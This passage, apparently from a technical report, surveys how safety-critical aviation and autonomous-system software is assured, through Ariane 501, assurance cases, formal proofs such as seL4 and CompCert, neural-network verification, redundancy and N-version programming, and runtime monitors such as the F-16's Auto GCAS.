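Partitioning can't separate the physical effects of two programs. Rushby warns in *Compositional Assurance* that programs can interact through the equipment they control, and that these interfaces can be overlooked. The spoilers and the thrust reversers both slow the aircraft, so a change in one alters the conditions in which the other works, even if their programs never exchange data. Rushby presented his scheme as an outline that still needed mathematical analysis and practical trials. The scheme also covers approval for a given aircraft, so someone still has to check the contracts when a program moves to another aircraft.

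### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 because nobody had done such a check properly. The rocket measured its position and motion with inertial units almost identical to those that had worked well on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) explains what happened.

One routine aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in the last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they didn't want to alter software that worked.

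Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a value related to that velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest number that fits in the 16-bit integer where the software tried to store it. The software treated the error as a hardware failure and shut the unit down. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned sharply, broke up and destroyed itself.

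Years earlier, engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

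Two stages of testing could have caught the error. The supplier tested the unit in harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 was expected to impose, but never with an Ariane 5 trajectory. Later, engineers ran many simulated flights with much of the real equipment connected, but replaced the inertial units with software models. They did so because they considered the units already qualified, doubted that test signals would be accurate enough and could simulate failures only with a model. The board called these arguments technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that testing the unit alone, or its record on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5. When investigators ran the unit's software with data from the flight, the failure recurred.

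MC/DC probably wouldn't have helped, because tests with Ariane 4 values execute the faulty instruction without error. Rushby's contracts would have been more useful, because they would have required the supplier to state the limit on horizontal velocity and what the unit would transmit after a failure. The board recommended that every restriction on the use of such equipment be made explicit.

The project had designed each level of testing to check what the previous level could not. This avoids duplicate tests, but it leaves a gap if an earlier level covered less than people thought. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised deliberate overlaps between tests of equipment, rocket stages and the whole system. It also promised a better flow of information in both directions, so that equipment makers would know how a rocket would use their product.

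### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out the argument that connects test results and assumptions to a claim of safety. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe the most widely used diagram for such arguments, called Goal Structuring Notation. Its authors break a main claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly with evidence. For the spoilers, a small part of the tree might look like this:

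- **Main claim:** on this aircraft type, the software never opens the ground spoilers in flight.
  - **Claim 1:** the program follows the landing rule. *Evidence:* requirements-based tests and the MC/DC results.
  - **Claim 2:** no other program can disturb it. *Evidence:* the platform maker's partitioning analysis.
  - **Claim 3:** the landing rule is never satisfied in flight. *Evidence:* hardware-in-the-loop simulations and flight tests. *Assumption:* airflow never spins the lowered wheels fast enough to count as a landing.

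The evidence for claim 2 may come from the platform maker's own assurance case. Wei and colleagues describe how engineers can keep such cases as separate modules and join them with contracts. If the manufacturer later builds a faster version of the aircraft, the assumption under claim 3 is an obvious one to recheck.

Adler and Klaes argue that an auditor who follows an ordinary safety standard can inspect every required document without understanding why together they show that the system is safe. This matters most when a new kind of machine differs from those the standard's writers had in mind. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) judge an assurance case by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws one step at a time, without testing the complete system.

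Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, mention a preliminary safety case for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces that ran to 200 pages. Engineers usually write safety cases by hand, which is slow and invites errors, and the arguments can contain gaps and logical fallacies. Industry often uses free text, which can be ambiguous, but Sivakumar and colleagues consider fully formal notations unmanageable in practice. According to Wei and colleagues, a design change can invalidate part of a case, and engineers mostly trace such effects by hand.

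A tidy tree can also omit a claim, and the applicant who draws it has an incentive to make it look complete. A case for Ariane 5's inertial unit might have cited its successful flights on Ariane 4 as evidence. The engineers had an argument for leaving the three variables unprotected, but the board found that the volume of documents had hidden it from outside reviewers. It recommended that people from outside the project review the specifications, code and justifications, and judge whether the arguments were sound instead of just confirming that somebody had done the checks.

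## Proving software correct

A test covers only the inputs someone tries, so four tests of the spoiler software could all pass even though its brackets were in the wrong place. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a precise specification, and it covers every input. Engineers need a specification in a formal language, such as "the spoilers open only if (A and B) or C is true", and either the program or a mathematical model of it. Once they have a proof, a computer can recheck it at any time. If they can't find one, the program or the specification may be wrong, or the proof may be too hard for them.

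A proof about a program gives more assurance than a proof about a model, because a programmer can make mistakes when turning the model into code. Every model also leaves things out, so Fisher and colleagues advise checking any result from a model against the real environment.

### An invariant for a radiation machine

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients doses hundreds of times too high in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987. Suppose a much simpler machine has a beam that is on or off and a shield that is in or out. It starts with the beam off and the shield out, and it has four commands:

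- **Insert shield** always works.
- **Remove shield** works only if the beam is off.
- **Beam on** works only if the shield is in.
- **Beam off** always works.

The designers want to prove that the beam is never on unless the shield is in place. A claim that must be true in every state the machine can reach is called an invariant, and they can prove this one by induction. The beam is off at the start, so the claim is true then. Now suppose it is true at some moment. "Insert shield" leaves the shield in. "Remove shield" runs only when the beam is off, and leaves it off. "Beam on" runs only when the shield is in, and leaves it in. "Beam off" leaves the beam off. The claim is therefore still true after any one command, and so after any number of them.

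Real software can't detect the shield directly, so suppose it keeps a flag that "insert shield" sets, "remove shield" clears and "beam on" checks. The claim is still true, but the induction no longer works, because the claim allows a state in which the beam is off, the shield is out and the flag is wrongly set. From that state, "beam on" would turn on the beam without the shield. The designers need a second invariant, that the flag is set only when the shield is in. All four commands preserve the two invariants together. In a large program, finding these extra invariants can take most of the effort.

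### Model checking and theorem proving

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. The machine with the flag has eight combinations of beam, shield and flag, and can reach only three of them. If a programmer forgot the condition on "remove shield", the checker would return a counterexample: insert shield, beam on, remove shield. Engineers value these counterexamples for debugging, and they can run a checker on a half-finished design. But each extra true-or-false variable doubles the number of combinations, so a hundred variables give about 10³⁰. Model checkers have ways to avoid listing states one at a time, but they still fail on large programs. According to Fisher and colleagues, the worst bottlenecks are writing the model and the requirement.

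In theorem proving, a person constructs the argument and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. This method can handle systems with infinitely many states, such as one whose speed can be any real number. But it takes much more expertise, and a failed proof doesn't produce a counterexample, so the user has to work out what went wrong.

### What engineers have proved, and at what cost

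Paris Métro line 14 has run without drivers since 1998. Its safety-critical software was developed with the B method. Engineers using this method refine an abstract specification in steps until they can translate it into code, and prove at each step that the new version satisfies the previous one. The developers translated about 110,000 lines of B into 86,000 lines of Ada code. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the method, later counted about 27,800 proofs. Software did more than nine-tenths of them, and engineers spent about seven person-months on the rest. Later testing found no bugs in the proved software. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims that the software has remained reliable for more than 25 years. CLEARSY sells the proof tool, so it has an interest in the claim, though a serious failure on a busy city line would have been hard to hide. The proof did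 not cover faults in the processors, which the designers guarded against separately.

The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one bug in it can affect every program on the computer. Such a kernel could also enforce the partitioning that lets flight programs share a computer. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C code do what an abstract specification requires. The proof has two steps, from the specification to a detailed design and from that design to the code. In the first step, 80% of the effort went into invariants.

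Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, of which nine went into general tools that others could reuse. Together they cost $362 per line of code. The team estimated that a second, similar kernel would cost $127 a line, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 for a conventional high-security certification, which has weaker requirements. Early users had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144, mostly typing errors, misread specifications and incomplete updates. In one place, the code checked for the wrong value when no interrupt was active. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

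Klein and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed limit of 481 microseconds on the time the kernel could take to respond to an interrupt. The longest delay they measured was 95 microseconds, and the true worst case lies between the two. An engineer might therefore promise too fast a response by relying on the measurement, or buy a faster processor than the system needs by relying on the analysis.

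For incremental certification, the cost of proving a changed program again matters at least as much as the cost of the first proof.

| Change to seL4 | Work to prove it again |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, about a day to write | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones, a day to write | About a week at most |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, several person-months to write | 1.5–2 person-years |
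| Single-use permissions to reply to a message, under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change was small but broke invariants that much of the kernel depended on. A certifier therefore can't estimate how much work a modification will take from the number of lines it touches. The team could at least find the proofs that no longer worked quickly, because a computer rechecked all of them after every change.

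The proofs rest on assumptions about the hardware, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and cache management. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that reviewing a short list of such assumptions is far easier than reviewing thousands of lines of code. The list depends on the processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V the proof extends to the compiled machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Not every property is proved for every configuration, so a buyer has to check which ones are proved for the version on the vehicle.

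CompCert, a C compiler, addresses the same weak point with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. A team led by Xavier Leroy at the French institute Inria wrote the proof, which took about six person-years. Researchers then tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs. As the seL4 project quotes them, they found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler but none in CompCert's. They had used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. The faults they had found in earlier versions of it were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

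ACAS X is the FAA's successor to the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. It chooses its advice from a very large table of scores that a computer optimised in advance. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities used a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete commands with continuous motion to work out the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice will keep two aircraft apart. They then compared these safe regions with the table of a development version, instead of trying to prove the table correct. In 2015 they reported cases where the system gave advice that their theorem didn't support. The theorem assumes that the pilot responds promptly and that the other aircraft flies straight, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the other aircraft turns.

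HACMS, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter called Little Bird. Professional hackers with access to a less critical part of its computer system could not reach the flight controls. This is good evidence that the helicopter resisted intruders, but not that it flew safely.

### Credit for proof in aviation

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has a supplement on formal methods called DO-333. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) calls the supplement crucial because software on an uncrewed aircraft has to make decisions that a pilot used to make. Under DO-333, an applicant can use proof in place of some reviews and tests, one objective at a time. The applicant must show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and must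 justify every assumption.

Coverage measurements such as MC/DC make little sense for code that was proved correct instead of tested. The applicant instead has to show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete and that the program contains no unintended code or data flows. If the proofs are about source code, the applicant also has to show that the compiler preserved the proved properties. Some tests on the real flight computer are still required, because a proof about a program can't show that the processor, memory and wiring behave as the engineers assumed.

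Airbus had already replaced unit tests with proofs for some of the A380's software before DO-333 appeared in 2011. The supplement mostly gave other applicants a recognised way to do the same. It helps only with requirements that applicants can state formally, and people must still judge whether the set of requirements is complete.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, so engineers can prove things about it even though it has no readable rules to check against a specification. Many networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A tiny network might add two of these units, one receiving *x* and the other −*x*, with *x* anywhere from −1 to 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick bound on the sum is 0 to 2. That is too loose to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. If the verifier treats negative and positive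 values of *x* separately, one unit is always zero in each case, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. Larger verifiers do much the same, calculating bounds and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, every unit doubles the number of cases.

The first well-known results were for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Its table took up about two gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in about three megabytes. Each had 300 units and received five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University used a solver called Reluplex to check properties such as "if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn". Some checks took many hours, but the researchers confirmed most of the properties they tried and found a counterexample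 to at least one.

Verifiers can now handle much larger networks. Since 2022 the field's annual competition has included problems about VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allow only a few pixels to change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that scale to realistic networks for control and perception, including networks that label every pixel in an image. Researchers have also verified an emergency braking controller together with a model of the car, which is closer to what a certifier needs than a proof about the network alone. Zheng and colleagues don't think proving a whole foundation model correct is a sensible aim. Such models are very large, partly random and open-ended in meaning, and many safety properties concern how the model interacts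 with the rest of the vehicle.

The kind of property being proved may now matter more than the size of the network. ACAS Xu receives distances and speeds, so engineers can write down what it should do. For a camera network, the usual property is local robustness, which means that if the network labels a particular photograph "pedestrian", no pixel change below a set size will alter that label. A proof of this covers a very large number of slightly altered versions of the photograph, but not a photograph of the same pedestrian taken a second later from a different angle.

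### Language models as proof writers

Proof is expensive mainly because people have to write it. Gernot Heiser, one of the developers of seL4, reported in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) that seL4's correctness proof needed over 20 lines for each line of C, almost all written by hand. He proposed generating proofs automatically as one way to cut the cost.

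Language models are well suited to writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects a wrong proof however plausible it looks. Zheng and colleagues recommend a loop in which a model proposes a program, specification or proof, an independent tool checks it, and the model uses any errors to try again. If the checker is small and reliable, nobody has to trust the model. In 2024 a team led by Microsoft researchers published AutoVerus, which used a language model to write proofs about Rust programs. It succeeded on more than 90% of 150 benchmark tasks. These were small programs, so the result doesn't show that a model could find the invariants of a whole kernel, though models have improved a great deal since then.

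The figures for seL4 give a rough upper limit on the savings. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel and its proof would take eight person-years, or $127 a line. Building the first kernel took 2.2 person-years, and writing its formal models took about half a person-year. If an AI model wrote every proof at no cost and the rest of the work took as long as before, the cost would fall to about $43 a line. The savings on modifications could matter more, because a manufacturer that could re-prove its software overnight would have less reason to delay a safety fix.

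In microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), Heiser criticises a peer-reviewed paper whose table seemed to show a three- to fourfold improvement on seL4, measured in lines of proof per line of code. He considers the flaw widespread. Lines written for an automatic prover and for a proof assistant are not comparable units of work, and neither figure includes the time spent on the specification. A certifier would find it more useful to know the effort per verified function, including the time people spent reviewing what the function was meant to do.

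### What a proof leaves open

Formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as the seL4 project puts it. A radiation machine whose beam never comes on satisfies the invariant but treats no patients. Fisher and colleagues similarly describe an air traffic system that prevents all conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They want regulators to specify how much a system must do as well as what it must avoid.

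Some requirements go unwritten because people take them for granted, but they have to be spelled out for software. For example, no rule requires pilots to keep checking that both wings are attached, because a human pilot would notice if one came off.

A proof can also depend on a false assumption about the world. In the radiation machine, the second invariant links a flag in memory to the position of a metal shield. If the switch that detects the shield sticks, the flag is set while the shield is out, and the beam comes on even though every line of the proof is valid. Similarly, engineers could have proved that Ariane 5's inertial unit never overflowed by assuming that the rocket flew like Ariane 4.

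Perception is the hardest part to prove correct. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) consider the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Engineers have to break it into how the car perceives a pedestrian, what it decides and how it brakes. Verifying each part may be feasible, but the parts are described in different ways, and connecting them is hard. The stopping distance is easy to express as a formula, but "pedestrian" is not, because nobody can state which arrays of pixels contain one. A formula for "pedestrian" would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van and exclude a life-sized figure on a poster.

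Nobody has a formal specification of "combatant" either, and that term is even harder to define. Two people can look identical to a camera even if only one is a lawful target, and a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target but still wears the same uniform. More computing power would not solve this problem, because a verifier needs a specification to check the network against.

### Proving the decisions separately

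Fisher and colleagues respond by dividing an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer deals with situations that the rules don't fit, much as good airmanship does for a pilot. For example, a drone about to crash might have to cross a forbidden boundary into empty land to avoid coming down on a town.

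Different methods suit different layers. Engineers can analyse the reactions layer with the mathematics of continuous motion, and model-check the rules layer because its rules are explicit. For the principles layer, researchers have model-checked programs written in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. This lets them verify why the software chose an action as well as what it did. The reason matters because a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored needs a different remedy from one that speeds to avoid a crash.

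The crucial step is to separate decisions from perception. For the parcel drone, engineers might prove that the software never orders a descent while its perception system reports a person below. In the proof, "person" is a label that is either present or absent, so engineers don't have to define what a person is. Patchett and colleagues describe similar work in which researchers showed that an uncrewed aircraft's decision software matched a pilot's decisions at a basic level. They would then connect the proved software to simulated aircraft, sensors and weather to find where it has difficulty. However, they doubt that regulators would certify an aircraft on simulated evidence alone.

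The separation lets a certifier see which claims are proved and which rest on statistics, but it doesn't improve perception. If the drone's camera misses one person in a thousand, the drone will descend towards that person, and its proved rules will permit it. Separation is most useful where bad decisions cause many of the failures. It is least useful where the machine usually decides well but misidentifies what is in front of it, as an armed system would if it mistook a farmer for a soldier.

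It also requires a decision layer that engineers can isolate. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such layer. Zheng and colleagues propose building one in, with an explicit description of the scene between the network and the software that acts on it. They argue that, along with a label such as "pedestrian", a perception system should supply its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which the label is reliable, and that it should be able to output "unknown". Engineers can then prove what the machine does when the output is uncertain, for instance that the drone climbs away or that a weapon holds fire.

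This design would also make it easier to approve changes in steps. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer that replaces the perception network need not verify the whole system again if it can show that the new network meets the same contract as the old one. The proof about decisions would still apply. The manufacturer would need data to support the claim that the network recognises people as often as the contract requires. In service, a runtime monitor could check some of the contract's assumptions.

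## Redundancy, voting and runtime monitors

A correct program still stops when its processor fails, so designers of critical systems install several computers and compare their outputs. Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and it obeys any command on which at least two of them agree. It loses control if two computers fail in the same hour. There are three possible pairs, so the rate is:

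3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million hours.

That is over 3,000 times better than one computer, but only if the failures are independent. If 1% of each computer's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, those shared failures happen once in a million hours, about 33 times as often as the independent ones. Adding a fourth or fifth computer wouldn't reduce them. Meeting the limit of one in a billion with these computers would require that no more than one failure in 100,000 be shared.

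A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several redundant parts. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Designers try to prevent such failures by giving each computer its own power supply and wiring and by placing the computers in different parts of the aircraft. These measures don't protect against a mistake in software that all the computers run. On Ariane 5's first flight, the backup unit ran the same software as the primary and failed in the same way.

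The calculation also assumes that somebody repairs a failed computer within the hour. On a ten-hour flight without repairs, each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the chance of losing two is about 3 in a million. That averages ten times the earlier hourly rate. The risk is higher still if a spare has been broken for a month without anyone noticing, so a certifier needs to know how often mechanics check the spares.

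Voting also increases the error rate when independent components are each wrong more than half the time. If three such components are each wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

Two computers can expose a fault by disagreeing, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. For some functions, detecting the fault is enough. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on separate processors. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects and the crew can still land safely. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. An aircraft can't disconnect its elevators, so another computer has to take over.

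### When a faulty part sends conflicting data

A vote works only if the computers start from the same data. Suppose a damaged sensor outputs a voltage halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1. One computer may read it as 0 and another as 1, although both are working properly. A fault that gives different information to different receivers is called Byzantine, after a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan while some are traitors.

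Three units can't tolerate even one Byzantine fault. Suppose unit A sends a command to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B receives "climb" from A, but C reports that A sent "descend". Either A is faulty and sent conflicting commands, or C is faulty and misreported the command. B can't tell which, because it receives the same two messages in both cases. If C is faulty, B must follow A's command and climb, so it must also climb when A is faulty. By the same reasoning, C must descend if it received "descend" directly from A. So if A is faulty and sends conflicting commands, B climbs and C descends, even though both are healthy.

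A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. A sends its command to the other three, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values it now has. If A is faulty, B, C and D all have the same three values and reach the same decision. If D is faulty instead, B has the correct value from both A and C, which outvote whatever D sends.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a system needs 3*f* + 1 units to tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, so it needs four units for one fault and seven for two. With only 3*f* units, the argument about A, B and C applies to three groups of *f*, with every unit in one group faulty. Fewer units are enough if they sign their messages with signatures that others can't forge, because C could then no longer misreport A's command.

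These faults are rare but do happen. In 2008, while technicians were fuelling a space shuttle, its four main computers began to disagree. Engineers traced the trouble to a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all four.

### The flight computers of Boeing and Airbus

Boeing and Airbus both use dissimilar computers to reduce common-cause failures, but they vary different parts of the design. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processors from different makers. All nine processors run the same source code, translated by three different compilers. A flaw in one processor type or compiler would therefore affect three processors, and the other six would outvote them, but a mistake in the source code would affect all nine.

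Boeing reportedly first planned to have three teams write separate programs. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that the engineers no longer considered the teams' work independent, and Boeing went back to a single program.

Airbus uses separately written programs. On the A320, two types of computer from different manufacturers control pitch and roll. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel with different software, which makes four programs in all. If the two channels of a computer disagree, that computer switches itself off and another takes over.

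The Airbus design gives some protection against programming mistakes that the 777's design would not catch, but requires more programs to be written and certified. Neither design protects against a wrong requirement. The A330 that pitched without command near Learmonth also had dissimilar computers, but the flaw was in the specified method for screening sensor data, so programming that method twice would not have removed it.

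### Do separately written programs fail separately?

N-version programming means writing several programs for the same task, on the theory that different programmers make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people tend to go wrong on the same difficult parts of a problem. In 1984 they had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other.

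The programs had to determine from radar data whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification. Each student got 15 sets of test data with the right answers. To be accepted, each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

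Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared them with a reference program that had already been through several million tests. To pass on an input, a program had to get 241 results right, most of them from intermediate steps. Six programs never failed. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the worst on 0.9%. But eight programs failed together on some inputs, and a statistical test rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

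Voting helps less when programs tend to fail on the same inputs, as figures in Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* show. If programs with an average failure rate of 0.0007 failed independently, two out of three would fail together on about 3 × 0.0007² of inputs, or 1.5 in a million. The observed rate for groups of three was about 40 in a million. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer than with a single program, compared with more than 400 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

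Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was the leading advocate of N-version programming. He and several of his former students disputed the experiment, blaming its results on a casual development process, "classroom programmers" and an acceptance test that was too small. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

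Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had lower failure rates than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also said that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a vote compares outputs. In their own programs, faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code had caused failures on the same inputs. For example, one programmer might mishandle three points in a straight line and another might badly round an angle close to 180 degrees, and the same radar track would make both programs fail. They said the UCLA group had never tested for independence. A NASA-led team had tested for it with 20 programs, using a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence.

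Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. They agreed that their procedures would not have been sufficient for life-critical software, and claimed only that independence failed for this problem. It is less certain how much dependence between programs reduces the benefit of using several. In the NASA experiment, the average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and groups of three failed on 0.02%, which is only about twice the rate that the same rough calculation predicts for independent programs. A certifier therefore can't assume that dependence reduces the benefit of a second program by a standard amount.

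An applicant also can't establish by testing the actual product that separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that airliners need, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to take it as given. Separately written programs can still be worthwhile, but the applicant can't multiply their failure rates together.

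The question has come back because language models write programs cheaply, and cost used to be the main objection to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many implementations of one specification. Programs from a single model, or from models trained on much the same code, may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

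### The interlock missing from the Therac-25

A backup that works on a different principle can offer more independence than another copy of the program. The Therac-25 radiation machine lacked such a backup, though its predecessor had one. The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment into a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, the patient received a massive overdose.

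The older Therac-20 had hardware circuits, separate from the computer, that blocked the beam if the turntable was in the wrong position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from earlier machines. The company's safety analysis excluded programming errors but estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion.

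At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons during the roughly eight seconds the software took to set the machine's magnets. The software did not register the correction, and the strong beam used for X-rays came on with no target in its path. This happened to two patients at the clinic within a month, and both died.

In their 1993 investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported that the Therac-20's software contained the same fault. On that machine the hardware blocked the beam, and the only symptom was blown fuses. This rare comparison of the same mistake in machines with and without the safeguard is strong evidence for independent interlocks. A different software fault caused a later Therac-25 overdose. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped its check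 of the turntable. The Therac-20's circuits would have stopped that beam too, because they responded to the turntable's position regardless of why it was wrong. The manufacturer eventually added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25.

### Monitors that take over

A runtime monitor is a simple trusted component that checks a complex one and takes over before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. It can't just block every command, as an interlock blocks a beam, because a moving vehicle could then crash. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that only brings the vehicle to safety, and a rule for switching between them.

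Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s², and braking starts half a second after the decision to switch to it. The vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during that delay. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, here 400/10 = 40 metres. The monitor must therefore switch when the obstacle is 50 metres away.

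The distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | 15 m |
| 20 m/s on a wet road, braking at 2.5 m/s² | 90 m |
| 20 m/s, but the complex controller is still accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m |

The last row is easy to overlook because the complex controller keeps control until the brakes come on. The monitor also needs a margin for errors in measured distance and for the time between checks. If its sensor can detect obstacles only 60 metres away, the vehicle can't travel faster than about 16 m/s on the wet road. The definition of the operating domain should therefore include these figures.

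The rule works like the invariants used to prove software correct. Engineers define a set of states from which the simple controller can always stop the vehicle in time, then prove that the monitor switches to that controller before the vehicle leaves the set. The proof doesn't depend on the complex controller, which could contain a neural network or an undiscovered fault.

This makes the design attractive for incremental certification. The US Air Force handbook *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020) calls the design run time assurance and compares it to a sandbox in which unverified software can operate. Testers can try new versions of that software quickly because the trusted parts stay the same. In principle, an applicant could reserve the most demanding verification for the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. The applicant would also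 have to show that a fault in the complex controller can't disturb those parts, for instance by tying up a processor they share.

### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is the most successful monitor in military aviation. Fighter pilots can black out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

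Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighter squadrons, describes the second priority as activating only when a collision would otherwise happen. Preventing collisions comes last because a monitor that pulls up during low-level attack runs would endanger the mission, and pilots would switch it off. Waiting until the last moment reduces false alarms but leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

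The system entered service in 2014. By Lockheed Martin's latest count, reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. One student pilot passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre and regained consciousness when the aircraft was already recovering. The US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

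The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground. The laboratory helped develop the system, and the number of saves can't confirm that figure without the number of crashes it failed to prevent. The saves are still convincing evidence that the monitor works, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would be unlikely to survive without it.

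Auto GCAS also has an unusually favourable task. The ground doesn't move, surveyors have mapped it in advance, and climbing is nearly always safe.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and carry experimental flight software. In December 2022, developers in a DARPA programme put AI agents in control of it for the first time, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

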